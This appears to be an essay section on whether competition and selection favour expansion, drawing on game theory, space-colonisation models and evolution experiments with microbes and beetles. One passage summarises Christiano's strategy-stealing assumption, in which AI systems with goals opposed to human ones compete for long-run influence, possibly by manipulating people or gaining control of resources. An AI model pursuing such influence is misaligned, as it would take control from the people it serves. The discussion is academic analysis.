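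When the resource is alive, selection among its consumers can reduce the energy that reaches them. Suppose grass at level R regrows by 0.4 × R × (1 − R/10) a period, which is fastest when the pasture is half full, and the grazers' growth rises in proportion to the grass. Grazers whose population holds steady when the grass is at level 5 will keep it there, and it regrows by 1 unit a period. A rival type that can hold steady at level 1 grazes the pasture down to that level and starves the first type out. The grass then regrows by only 0.36 units a period, so selection has cut the energy that reaches grazers by almost two-thirds.

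The constraints that Lotka allowed for could explain this, since more careful grazers could not have survived beside the others. Lotka said that the meaning of "compatible with the constraints" remained to be established, and anyone using his principle to make forecasts, or testing energy capture in a laboratory, would have to work it out for each environment.

Van Valen focused on energy, as Lotka did, but gave conflict a larger part. In *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, he assumed that each organism strives to get as much of a limited supply as it can, and derived conflict, extinction and differential expansion from this. In Tilman's model, extinction and differential expansion occur without conflict of the ordinary kind. A and B never meet, and neither could defend itself by guarding what it holds, because the outcome depends on a resource that belongs to nobody until something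 consumes it.

### Hawks, doves and owners

Places, territories and stores are different because an occupant can fight for them. *Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions* (2014) argues that neither r nor K captures success in such contests, and adds a third quantity, c, to the logistic equation for purely relative competitiveness. At low density only the speed of reproduction matters, but crowding strengthens selection through territorial contests. Selection for higher c can produce escalation, with each generation fighting harder than the last over the same territories, without making the population any larger.

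Whether an animal benefits from fighting over a resource depends on how much harm fighting does. The standard model is the hawk-dove game, which comes from the work of John Maynard Smith and George Price in the early 1970s. Two animals meet over a resource that adds V to the winner's fitness. A hawk always fights, and a dove always gives way to a hawk. Two doves split the resource or decide by chance which one gets it. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource or suffering an injury that lowers its fitness by C, so the average change in fitness for each is (V − C)/2.

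Let V = 2 and C = 6, and let p be the share of hawks. A hawk gets −2 against another hawk and 2 against a dove, an average of 2 − 4p. A dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against another dove, an average of 1 − p. The averages are equal when p = 1/3, or V/C in general. Below that share hawks do better and become more common, and above it they do worse. The share of hawks therefore settles at one-third, although each hawk still fights as readily as before.

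The average payoff at that point is 2/3, whereas doves in an all-dove population would get 1 each. The doves cannot keep that advantage, because a lone hawk among them gets 2. If the loss from injury is smaller than the value of the prize, with C = 1 for example, hawks take over completely, and each gets 0.5. This is close to what the argument from competition predicts, except that the hawks hold no more in total than the doves did, and fighting has reduced their payoffs.

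Maynard Smith also considered a strategy called *bourgeois*, in which an animal fights like a hawk for a place it already holds and gives way like a dove when another animal got there first. If each animal is the owner in half of its contests, with V = 2 and C = 6, the payoffs to the strategy in each row are as follows.

| Strategy | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
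| Hawk | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bourgeois | −1 | 1.5 | 1 |

In a population of bourgeois animals, a rare hawk wins whenever it meets an intruder but gets into a costly fight whenever it meets an owner. It averages 0 while everyone around it gets 1. A rare dove gets 0.5. Neither can spread, so the rule is stable. The general condition for hawks to fail is

3V/4 − C/4 < V/2

which reduces to C > V. The rule can also get started. In the mixed population with one-third hawks, a rare bourgeois animal earns the same 2/3 as everyone else, and it pulls ahead as soon as there are enough of its own kind for them to meet one another.

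Selection has then produced a population whose members defend all they hold without taking anything from others. Premise 5 treats defence and expansion as going together, but here defence occurs without expansion. There is also hardly any fighting, because the owner's readiness to fight is enough to make intruders leave.

Under these payoffs, the reverse rule, in which owners always give way to intruders, is just as stable. The animals avoid fighting because both can recognise a difference between them, which need not have anything to do with strength. If both think they arrived first, they fight. The model also assumes that every animal is an owner half the time. An animal that has no place, and will die without one, may value a place at 8. It then expects (8 − 6)/2 = 1 from attacking an owner that always fights, and 0 from leaving. Respect for ownership is therefore likely to be weakest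 once unclaimed space has run out and growers keep producing offspring.

### Systems that last but do not reproduce

Many steering systems, unlike hawks and doves, have no offspring to inherit their strategies, so selection among them can act only on how long each one lasts. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, borrows an example from Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn into clay while the quartz hardly changes, so most beaches consist of quartz grains. As with the sieved gravel in Arthur's comparison, the quartz was there from the start, and its grains have not become tougher or more numerous.

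The same thing happens if 2,500 systems survive each period with probability 0.9 and another 2,500 with probability 0.99. After 100 periods, about 915 of the second kind remain, and most likely none of the first. Selection has raised the durable type's share of the population from half to all, even though its numbers have fallen by 63 per cent.

Bourrat built a series of computer models to find out what it takes to get beyond this. Each model starts with 5,000 individuals, and each individual has a randomly assigned chance between 0 and 0.99 of surviving a unit of time. In the first model, nobody reproduces and the population soon dies out. In the second, one individual can produce up to ten offspring per unit of time, but its offspring cannot reproduce. The parent dies before time 300, and everyone else is dead by about time 700.

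In the third model, offspring can inherit the ability to reproduce, though at most a fifth of them do. The population shrinks at first, then recovers to its full size by around time 100. However, the hardiest individuals, with a survival chance of 0.99, level off at about 5 per cent, because offspring still draw their survival chances at random. In the fourth model, offspring also inherit their survival chances, and the hardiest type takes over within 150 units of time. Finally, Bourrat let mutation change how reliably parents pass on the ability to reproduce. After about 100,000 units of time, more than 99.5 per cent of the population could reproduce.

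This last result is the best support these models give for the idea that expansion can arise among systems that lacked it. Reproduction begins as a rare and unreliable accident, and selection makes it nearly universal. But Bourrat put the first reproducer into the model, and the rules favoured its descendants. No individual could be immortal, so places kept opening up, and the program killed individuals at random whenever the population exceeded its starting size. Holders could not defend their places or install their own replacements, the two things that stopped the growers in the 1,000-place world.

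The biologist Ford Doolittle applies the idea of persistence to Gaia, James Lovelock's hypothesis that life on Earth helps to keep the planet habitable. Most Darwinians saw no way for selection to shape the biosphere, because there is only one and it has no offspring. Doolittle's *Darwinizing Gaia* considers extending Lewontin's conditions to include differences in persistence. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale 2020) also reworks those conditions so that they do not require reproduction.

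A biosphere, unlike a grain of quartz, can acquire protective features while it lasts. Suppose there are 1,000 biospheres, each with a 10 per cent risk of dying out per period. Each period, a survivor has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a feature that cuts its risk to 1 per cent. After 50 periods, about 58 biospheres remain, and 55 of them have the feature, because those that acquired it were more likely to survive. If the feature made no difference to survival, about 39 per cent of the survivors would have it. *Alternative mechanisms for Gaia* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) compared this process with pure chance in a simple model and found that selection by survival alone can improve a biosphere's prospects.

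*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) distinguishes this process from sequential selection, in which a single system passes through a series of states and stays longest in the stable ones. Neither process copies successes. If one biosphere in the example develops an excellent feature, the other 57 don't benefit, and each has to develop the feature for itself before dying.

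Persistence therefore favours robustness, and favours growth only where size helps a system to last. A large firm with cash reserves might outlive a small one in a recession, while a large animal might starve first in a drought. Systems that never reproduce can still come to hold more in total, as the growers in open space would if each grew by 5 per cent a period. But that growth comes from the rule each of them started with, since culling can only remove systems that follow other rules and adds nothing to what the rest hold.

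## Models of expansion into unclaimed space

Unclaimed territory is the most favourable setting for the argument that competition makes systems expand. If the first lineage to reach a site keeps it for good, faster lineages can gain sites without a fight. Where every site is already occupied, a lineage can expand only by evicting the occupants or outlasting them. The best-known models of expansion into unclaimed territory concern the settlement of outer space.

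### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson imagined colonists who spread between "oases", such as stars, by launching "seeds". A seed that lands at an empty oasis grows into a colony, which later launches more seeds. The colonists choose which oases to aim for, how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to send, and how far and how fast each one flies. They also choose how much to protect the seeds from dust and cosmic rays, which destroy many of them on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before landing on it.

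The number of living seeds that a colony delivers to the next site is roughly

G = R/(C × A)

where R is what the colony has built up by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. A longer stay raises R but delays the next generation. Faster or harder seeds cost more, and longer flights kill more of them.

Suppose every hop is 10 light years, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives. Two kinds of colony differ only in how long they wait.

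| | Patient colonies | Hasty colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Years at each oasis | 100 | 40 |
| Seeds launched | 100 | 10 |
| Seeds that survive | 10 | 1 |
| Years from one landing to the next | 120 | 60 |
| Distance covered in 1,200 years | 100 light years | 200 light years |

The patient colonies multiply tenfold each generation while the hasty ones barely replace themselves, but the hasty ones are twice as far out, where every oasis is still empty.

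Hanson's general argument has the same form. If colonies at the edge could regularly deliver more than one living seed each, some could give up part of the surplus to launch earlier or fly farther. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This can continue until no surplus is left, so colonists at a stable edge move at the highest average speed at which each colony's seeds still found one new colony on average (G = 1).

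That is why the colonists burn resources for speed. Suppose the risk per light year is constant and one unhardened seed in a trillion survives a long flight. Hardening the seeds enough to halve that risk raises survival to one in a million, and halving it again raises survival to one in a thousand. A colony at the edge would use up to a million times as many resources per seed to get the first of these improvements, and nearly everything it grows goes into seeds that fail.

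A small difference in speed can produce a clear lead if there are many sites to cross. A lineage that is 1 per cent faster than its rival leads by about 10 sites after crossing 1,000. Early on, chance can hide this advantage. If the duration of each hop varies at random by about 10 per cent, chance typically separates two equally fast lineages by 1.4 sites after 100 hops, more than the one-site lead from being 1 per cent faster. After 1,000 hops, chance accounts for about 4.5 sites and speed for 10, because the lead from speed grows in proportion to the number of hops, while the effect of chance grows only with its square root.

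Hanson therefore limited the result to cases where the process is long, the colonists' values differ or can change, and colonies are free to act on those values. Under these conditions, colonists at the edge need not want speed for its own sake, because those whose other goals slow them down fall behind. In another essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson added that colonists who choose not to replicate also become outnumbered. Biologists have since measured similar evolution at the edges of spreading populations.

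### Behind the edge

Accidents leave some colonies behind the edge, where others have already taken many of the oases. Hanson assumed that these colonists keep their ancestors' preferences and so try to catch up. Later generations stay longer at each oasis, because being a little nearer the edge is worth less to them. But they still won't tolerate sources of growth that are too slow. They have no reason to spend ages taking a star apart or collecting all its light if they can grow faster elsewhere.

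Hanson compared colonization to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Selection for speed therefore doesn't lead colonists to use all the available energy, although a loose reading of Lotka might suggest that it would. Hanson offered this as one explanation for why astronomers who surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. This is weak evidence for the model, because the stars would look the same if no colonists had ever come, and Hanson acknowledged that the finding isn't puzzling if such colonists hardly ever arise.

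The trunks also leave room for a slower second wave, which could live on what the first passed over. Hanson considered this one of the most serious gaps in the analysis. If the second wave sets out from the same place and moves at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it covers less than half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. But a slower lineage can persist on a frontier that a faster one has crossed, much as two consumers can coexist by living on different resources.

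Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that selection works against aggressive civilisations because they destroy themselves with their own weapons, leaving only peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. This could well be true of most civilisations, but it would keep the frontier empty only if it were true of practically all of them, including every faction inside each one, because a single surviving expander would find the whole frontier open.

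### Grabby civilisations

Rare exceptions are central to a later model. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilisations, which by definition expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. No new grabby civilisation can arise in space that one already controls.

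The model has three free parameters. The first, the power n, reflects how many improbable steps evolution has to complete on the way from dead matter to a grabby civilisation. The chance of completing them all within a given time rises as the time to the power n, so with n = 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations arise, and the third is how fast they expand.

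The power law implies that advanced life should mostly appear much later than now, on planets around long-lived stars, which makes humanity look oddly early. Grabby civilisations would explain this by imposing a deadline, since new civilisations could arise only in space that had not yet been taken. Hanson and colleagues estimated how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that astronomers see none. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that began a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible from here for a billion years before it arrived, compared with about 110 million years at 90 per cent of light speed. The lack of sightings therefore suggests that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand quickly, and Hanson and colleagues estimate their speed at more than half the speed of light.

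From these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Their estimate of expansion speed assumes that the expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges that assumption on the grounds that machines might spread with little visible trace. Hanson and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and accepted that current data would then put no limit on the speed.

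The difficulty for the argument from competition is that the model assumes expansion. Its equations describe where expanders would be, how large they would become and when they would meet, but not why anything would expand. The reasons come instead from life on Earth, where species, cultures and organisations have tended to move into new territory and selection has often favoured behaviour that helps them do so. Hanson and colleagues remarked that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to such effects, although they also said that these tendencies were hardly iron laws.

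In the model, what most civilisations do has little effect on who ends up with the space. If only one civilisation in 10,000 became grabby, the grabby ones would still occupy nearly all of it, while almost every civilisation that had ever existed stayed small. The model also makes no assumption about what happens after two grabby civilisations meet. They might fight, or they might respect the border like Maynard Smith's bourgeois animals.

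### A single power

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that if minds can be copied and redesigned, competition may favor those that spend their time on work and reproduction over those that spend it on art, friendship or play. In one of his scenarios, people hand over one mental function after another to efficient outside modules until nobody conscious is left. The resulting world would be richer and more complex than the present one, but might contain nothing that anyone now values.

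Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Such an agency could forbid the most ruthless ways of life or change which ones succeed, whereas a group that restrained only its own members would be outcompeted by everyone else. In terms of the frontier model, a singleton removes the colonies' freedom to act on different values. Hanson (2008) likewise thought the mix of "personalities" among humanity's descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

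The timing matters because a frontier is hard to police after it has opened. Hanson explained why to the computer engineer Wei Dai on a mailing list in March 1998. If colonists already move at the fastest sustainable speed, the resources needed to catch anyone who has slipped ahead rise roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. Pursuers can go faster only if each colony produces, on average, less than one surviving seed, so their numbers shrink with each generation. If their numbers halve each generation and they need 20 generations to catch up, about a million colonies must set out for one to arrive. If they need 40 generations, about a trillion must set out. Enforcers would have to travel with the frontier from the start, as Wei Dai suggested, and would then be under the same pressure to hurry as everyone else.

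### Expanding first

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation could compete for unclaimed space without giving up its values, even without a singleton. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to spread at the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians would lose the frontier if they stopped at every star to build a happy society, but they could spread at almost full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within their range, and build happy societies afterwards.

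Carrying the extra purpose would slow a probe very little. A probe already needs a huge store of information for navigation and manufacturing, and Shulman guessed that instructions for what to do later might add a billionth to that store and slow the journey by a trillionth. When the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is a thousandth of a site if each hop is 10 light years. Under the random variation assumed above, chance alone would separate two such lines by about 4,500 sites.

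The argument depends on the frontier being finite. On an infinite frontier, any penalty would eventually decide the contest. In the actual universe, the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so selection has only a limited distance in which to act. The pressure to burn resources also eases as the last sites fill up, because less is left to win.

If every civilisation follows this policy, each ends up with about the share that its starting position gave it, whatever its values, and selection has almost no effect. The growth is then largely reactive, because the Eudaimonians hurry in anticipation of rivals they may never meet. If they had kept to the pace they would have chosen in an empty universe, the Locusts would have taken the frontier by selection. Some of the Eudaimonians' growth is still built into their values, since more stars can hold more happy people. A civilisation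 with a goal as limited as a thermostat's would want a second star only for protection.

Competition would still select for patience. A lineage that stops to enjoy its holdings at 90 per cent of the reachable radius gives up 27 per cent of the volume to anyone who carries on. Hanson accepted Shulman's reasoning on condition that the colonists first compete as aggressively as the rest, which he thought would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. The plan also assumes that colonists can defend their stars with few resources once they stop expanding. If they cannot, they have to keep devoting resources to defence and may never reach the stage of happy lives.

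The purpose must also survive copying. Crossing 10 billion light years in hops of 10 light years takes a billion generations. If each generation has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the instructions, 99.9 per cent of lines of colonies are still faithful after 1,000 generations, but only 37 per cent after a million and practically none after a billion. If every colony instead keeps three independent digital copies and follows the majority, two must fail in the same generation, which lowers the risk to about three in a trillion. Then 99.7 per cent of lines remain faithful after a billion generations. Error correction protects only the stored text, so a colony of thinking beings could still read its instructions perfectly and decide to do something else.

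Fewer generations would reduce both problems. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives evolution many rounds to work, whereas long-range settlement involves few. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had argued that one solar system holds enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and that each probe could then copy itself and send probes to every star there. That takes about two generations instead of a billion. Such a plan isn't optimised for speed, so rivals could still put pressure on it, but the colonists' values would have very little time to diverge.

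### When strategies transfer

Paul Christiano (2019) stated a more general form of the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, with AI systems as the rivals. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with goals opposed to human ones could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy. That strategy would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If 99 of 100 equally powerful groups are human, the humans should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain symmetrical board games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

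Christiano did not claim that the assumption was always true, and listed ways in which it could fail:

- Developers may find it easier to build AI systems, or institutions, that pursue goals on which progress is easy to check.
- Values may drift as control over resources passes from one holder to the next.
- Humans are fragile. They have to stay alive and to avoid manipulation if they are to decide later what they want.
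- Some values may be easier to argue for than others.
- A threat to destroy things works better against those who value them.
- Reckless actors may accept risks of general ruin that others will not.
- Groups with simple or identical goals may coordinate more easily.
- Unusual considerations, such as the possibility of living in a simulation, may favour some values.
- People care about other things besides long-run influence, including their own lives now.

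Threats and recklessness can win one side more space than an equally strong rival. Suppose two sides can fight over a region, with a 30 per cent chance of victory for each and a 40 per cent chance that they ruin it for both. The first side values its own victory at 10, its rival's at 6 and ruin at 0. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8 to it, so it does better to give way and get 6. The second side also values its own victory at 10 but sees no value in its rival's, so fighting is worth 3 to it and giving way is worth nothing. The second side is therefore willing to fight, and it takes the whole region because the first gives way. The first side could also threaten to fight, but it would not want to carry out the threat.

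In the comments on the post, Wei Dai raised the further difficulty that humans may be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that defers to their short-term preferences may have to respect their mistakes. Christiano replied that he meant what people would prefer on reflection, including a preference for acquiring influence they can use later. But he added to his list of exceptions that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

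Christiano and Wei Dai also differed over people who care less than their rivals about the distant future. Christiano thought this might give the rivals a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics, and Wei Dai answered that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. A continuing loss would be worse. Suppose two groups start with equal resources that grow at the same rate. If one spends half its stock at the start and nothing afterwards, it will always have half as much as its rival. If it instead spends 1 per cent of its stock every period, it will have 37 per cent as much as its rival after 100 periods and less than 1 per cent as much after 500.

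## Experiments with living populations

Biologists can test parts of these models on organisms that complete a generation in minutes or weeks. In the most useful experiments, they start several populations from the same stock and change only the structure of the competition: whether the members share their food, how far they can migrate, or whether the fastest travellers stay together at the front. If the populations then come to differ in inherited traits, the structure is the likely cause.

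### Shared broth and separate droplets

*Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that dairies use to make cheese, can break down glucose by two routes. According to *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, when glucose enters the cells of an ordinary laboratory strain quickly, they turn it into lactate and gain two molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, from each glucose molecule. When glucose enters slowly, they make ethanol and acetate instead and gain three ATP. A mutant without the enzyme that makes lactate always uses the three-ATP route. It produces more cells from the same amount of glucose but cannot grow as fast as the ordinary strain.

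In an ordinary flask, fast-growing cells take the food that slower, more efficient cells leave. Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, gave each founding cell its own food supply by dispersing the medium in oil as tiny droplets and starting a separate population from a single cell in each. They then pooled the cells and used them to seed new droplets. A slow-growing, efficient mutant became more common from one transfer to the next, whereas in undivided cultures faster cells quickly eliminated such mutants. The researchers also let several strains evolve in droplets, and variants with a higher *yield* (more cell mass per unit of food) spread. The mutations responsible affected glucose uptake. Across the evolved strains, higher yield went with slower growth.

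A made-up example shows how much population structure can matter. Suppose the glucose in one droplet supports 200 cells of a fast strain or 300 of a thrifty one. If each strain founds 500 droplets, the harvest is 100,000 fast cells and 150,000 thrifty ones. The ratio of thrifty to fast cells grows by half with every transfer, so after ten transfers 98 per cent of the cells are thrifty. Now suppose the two strains share a flask, and the fast one doubles eight times before the glucose runs out while the thrifty one doubles six times. Each transfer cuts the ratio to a quarter of its previous value, so after five transfers only about one cell in a thousand is thrifty. The flask then also produces about a third fewer cells than it would if all of them were thrifty.

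Dividing the food among droplets favors the thrifty strain only because the experimenter waits until every droplet has run out of glucose, so finishing early gives no advantage. If the experimenter instead pooled the droplets as soon as the thrifty strain had doubled six times, each thrifty droplet would contribute 64 cells and each fast one 200.

The strain that uses less glucose per cell expands in the droplets. The strains no longer compete for glucose, but they still compete for places in the next round of droplets, and the more efficient strain takes nearly all of them because it produces more cells from the same amount of glucose. This advantage depends entirely on copying, because the extra cells matter only as founders of new droplets. A system that nobody copies could gain from efficiency only if its own supply lasted longer as a result.

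Attempts to repeat the result with other organisms had mixed outcomes. *Can genomic and phenotypic analyses unravel how the yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae evolves* (Cunnington and Pfeiffer, 2018) reported that yield rose in five of six lines of yeast. *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli* (Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues, 2021) reported that selection for yield did not change how much acetate the bacterium releases while it grows quickly on sugar. This was surprising because biologists often regard the release, called overflow metabolism, as wasteful. The researchers repeatedly grew and mixed millions of droplet cultures, and the cells became smaller, so the bacteria made more of them from the same food. The procedure favors the strain that founds the most droplets, and a small cell can found one as well as a large cell can. Van Valen's two grass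 plants illustrated the same problem with counting individuals.

Sharing can also reverse the outcome within a single round of growth. *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* reports an experiment with *phages*, the viruses that infect bacteria, in which researchers engineered one phage to release an enzyme that helps it attack bacteria with a protective capsule. This phage multiplied more than an unmodified one when each grew separately on such bacteria, but did worse when the two grew together, in five replicates. The enzyme floats free, so the unmodified phage could benefit from it while keeping its faster growth.

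### Local and wide migration

A phage that bursts its host early can infect new hosts sooner, but often leaves fewer offspring per host. In 2006, the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested how migration affects this trade-off. They kept *E. coli* and the phage T4 in multiwell plates and regularly moved samples into fresh medium. To create migration, they used a robot to carry small amounts of liquid between wells, which could be any two wells in some populations but had to be neighbours in others.

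The pattern of migration was enough to determine which kind of phage prevailed. When migration was local, "prudent" phages dominated. They killed their hosts more slowly than "rapacious" phages and produced more virus in total when they had a well to themselves. When migration was wide, rapacious phages took over, displacing prudent phages in any well that contained both.

Geneticists later traced the rapacious behaviour to mutations in a single gene, rI. An ordinary T4 phage delays bursting its host when other phages attack the same cell, which usually happens when uninfected hosts are scarce. Damage to rI removes this delay. Selection in the widely mixed wells therefore removed a restraint that T4 already had, much as a copying error removed the limit on type C in the earlier model. To that extent, local migration may have preserved restraint rather than created it.

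*Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* attributes the advantage of slower phages to the hosts they leave alive. Where neighbours are mostly relatives, a slower phage lets the bacteria become numerous before it exploits them, and its own descendants benefit. When the phages are thoroughly mixed, the fastest one uses up the hosts first. A more productive population can also survive longer without hosts. If each transfer dilutes a well tenfold and the well has no hosts left, a population that starts with ten times as many viruses lasts one transfer longer, which gives it another chance to reach a neighbouring well with live bacteria.

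Theorists mostly expect the same pattern in parasites. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains it by "self-shading". A parasite that spreads fast and harms its hosts severely soon uses up the susceptible hosts nearby, leaving most infected hosts surrounded only by other infected hosts. If the parasite cannot reach more distant hosts, the whole cluster may die out. Wide movement removes this disadvantage by connecting the parasite to fresh hosts.

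Restraint can also evolve when displacing one rival makes room for another. Some strains of *E. coli* release toxins called colicins. Toxin producers kill sensitive strains, sensitive strains outgrow resistant ones, and resistant strains outgrow producers, as in rock–paper–scissors. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review, describes how this cycle can prevent any one strain from taking over when the strains live in patches. If a resistant strain grows faster, it eliminates nearby producers, and sensitive cells can then move in and displace it. Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, found in simulations and in evolution experiments with *E. coli* that slower growth could evolve under these conditions if dispersal was limited.

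These results are good evidence that competition for a resource need not favour the greediest use of it, but weaker evidence against the idea that competition favours expansion. Prudent phages use up each well more slowly than their rivals do, but they spread over more wells. None of these experiments produced a lineage that reaches a modest size and then stops multiplying, as a thermostat stops the heating when a room reaches 20 degrees.

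Local structure can also favour fast killers, according to *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, a study of phages that infect another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The researchers began with phages from 12 populations that had evolved for 300 generations under conditions that produced slower or faster killing. They then followed 24 larger populations, each spread over 12 wells, for three transfers, or about 20 phage generations. Each well started with about 100 bacteria and 100 million viruses. The researchers needed so many viruses per bacterium because their fast strains killed quickly only when several viruses infected the same cell. That may limit how much separate wells can protect slow-killing viruses, since one can still share a host cell with a faster rival.

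Most of these set-ups contain only one or two species. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* (2026) describes phages in far more diverse communities. In closed containers, the researchers detected no evolution in one phage over 40 weeks, despite intense competition and massive outbreaks that must have killed many hosts. When they allowed migration between communities, existing genotypes recombined, and phages with many new mutations spread and replaced the older lineages. Migration supplied new variation as well as changing which organisms competed with each other.

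Applying the results to systems that can plan requires further assumptions. A phage with a damaged rI gene cannot notice that hosts are running out and restore the delay. Fishing crews sharing a lake could agree on a quota after one bad season, even if they mixed as freely as the phages in the widely connected wells. They could also all start fishing harder after hearing a rumour about a rival's new boat. Either change could happen without any crew disappearing or any successful crew being copied, so the migration pattern that favours restraint in phages might have little effect on the crews.

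### Populations that spread into empty habitat

Hanson's colonists race for unclaimed sites, and biologists can build a small version of this race with insects or plants. When a population spreads into empty habitat, the individuals that travel farthest end up together at the front. If they mate with one another and their tendency to travel is heritable, their offspring are likely to travel far too. Biologists call this *spatial sorting*. It can increase dispersal at the front even if far travellers have no more offspring than others. If they do have more, as they may because the front is less crowded, ordinary selection adds to the effect.

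Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, ran 18 invasions of bean beetles for ten generations of about 30 days each. They crossed beetles from ten inbred lineages to create a varied source population. Each invasion began with 25 males and 25 females in the first five dishes of a row of 144. Each dish held seven black-eyed peas, enough for roughly 40 beetles, and short tubes linked it to its neighbours. The researchers let the beetles move for two hours in each generation, then closed the tubes while the survivors bred.

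In nine of the invasions, the researchers shuffled the beetles after every bout of movement, which broke the link between a beetle's genes and its position without changing how many beetles lived in each dish. Suppose the front dish holds three beetles and a dish farther back holds 40. The researchers count them, mix all the beetles in the row together, and put three random beetles in the front dish and 40 in the other, with the original numbers of males and females in each. The front dish is as uncrowded as before and has as much food per beetle, but a beetle descended from far travellers is no more likely to breed there than any other.

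The comparison is close to the fixed-rule test. Beetles may well move in response to crowding, but those in shuffled invasions can do that too, so this flexibility alone cannot explain a difference between the treatments. Shuffling stops the selection that depends on genes staying linked to positions from one generation to the next. Some selection remains, because a beetle that leaves more offspring still contributes more genes to the mixture.

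After ten generations, the unshuffled invasions had spread 8.9 per cent farther on average. To check whether the difference was inherited, Ochocki and Miller raised descendants from both treatments under the same conditions and measured their movement. Descendants of the unshuffled beetles travelled farther but did not reproduce faster, so selection at the front had favoured movement rather than reproduction.

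In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (2017), Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne ran a similar test with red flour beetles. They started each population with 20 adults in a row of small boxes of flour and yeast, and followed 28 unshuffled and 29 shuffled populations for eight generations of 35 days. The unshuffled populations spread 6 per cent faster (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 11.6). When crowding was low, offspring of beetles from the front were 92 per cent more likely to leave their box than offspring of beetles from the starting point, and about 35 per cent more likely than offspring of shuffled beetles, though the confidence interval for the second figure just included zero.

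The same offspring of the front beetles had a growth rate 9.9 per cent lower than that of the shuffled populations. Beetles that moved more did not clearly reproduce less, so Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found little evidence of a trade-off between movement and reproduction. They thought a more likely cause was *gene surfing*, in which a few founders happen to carry harmful gene variants and pass them on to the descendants who populate the next stretch of habitat. The front can therefore advance faster even as its population's growth rate falls.

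A standard formula for the speed of a spreading population helps explain why the gain was small:

speed = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate without crowding and D measures how quickly individuals spread out. If D rises by 40 per cent and r falls by 10 per cent, the speed rises by only about 12 per cent. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues calculated from their own measurements that the speed could rise by at most 13 per cent. The 6 per cent rise they observed is consistent with that maximum because the beetles' traits had changed gradually over the experiment.

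A third experiment prevented genetic change more completely. Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, sowed 14 genotypes of thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, at one end of each of 80 rows of pots in a greenhouse. The plants almost always fertilise themselves, so their offspring are nearly clones. In half of the rows, the researchers let the genotypes spread and compete. In the other half, they replaced the seedlings in every generation with the same number drawn at random from the original 14 genotypes. These populations could still grow and spread, but a genotype that did well in one generation gained no advantage in the next. The experiment covered six generations of spread, each lasting about 100 days.

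Evolving populations spread 11 per cent farther than the controls where the pots touched, but the difference was only marginally significant (P = 0.060). In other rows, Williams and colleagues separated the pots by gaps of 4, 8 or 12 times the average distance a seed travels. With the widest gaps, evolving populations spread three times as far as the controls. Plants at the front became taller and better at dispersing as the gaps widened, and they became better competitors in every kind of row. Competitive ability probably mattered more with gaps because it takes many seeds to get one across a wide gap, which favours genotypes that keep producing seeds in a crowded pot. It remained unclear whether the gaps selected for dispersal itself or for some related trait.

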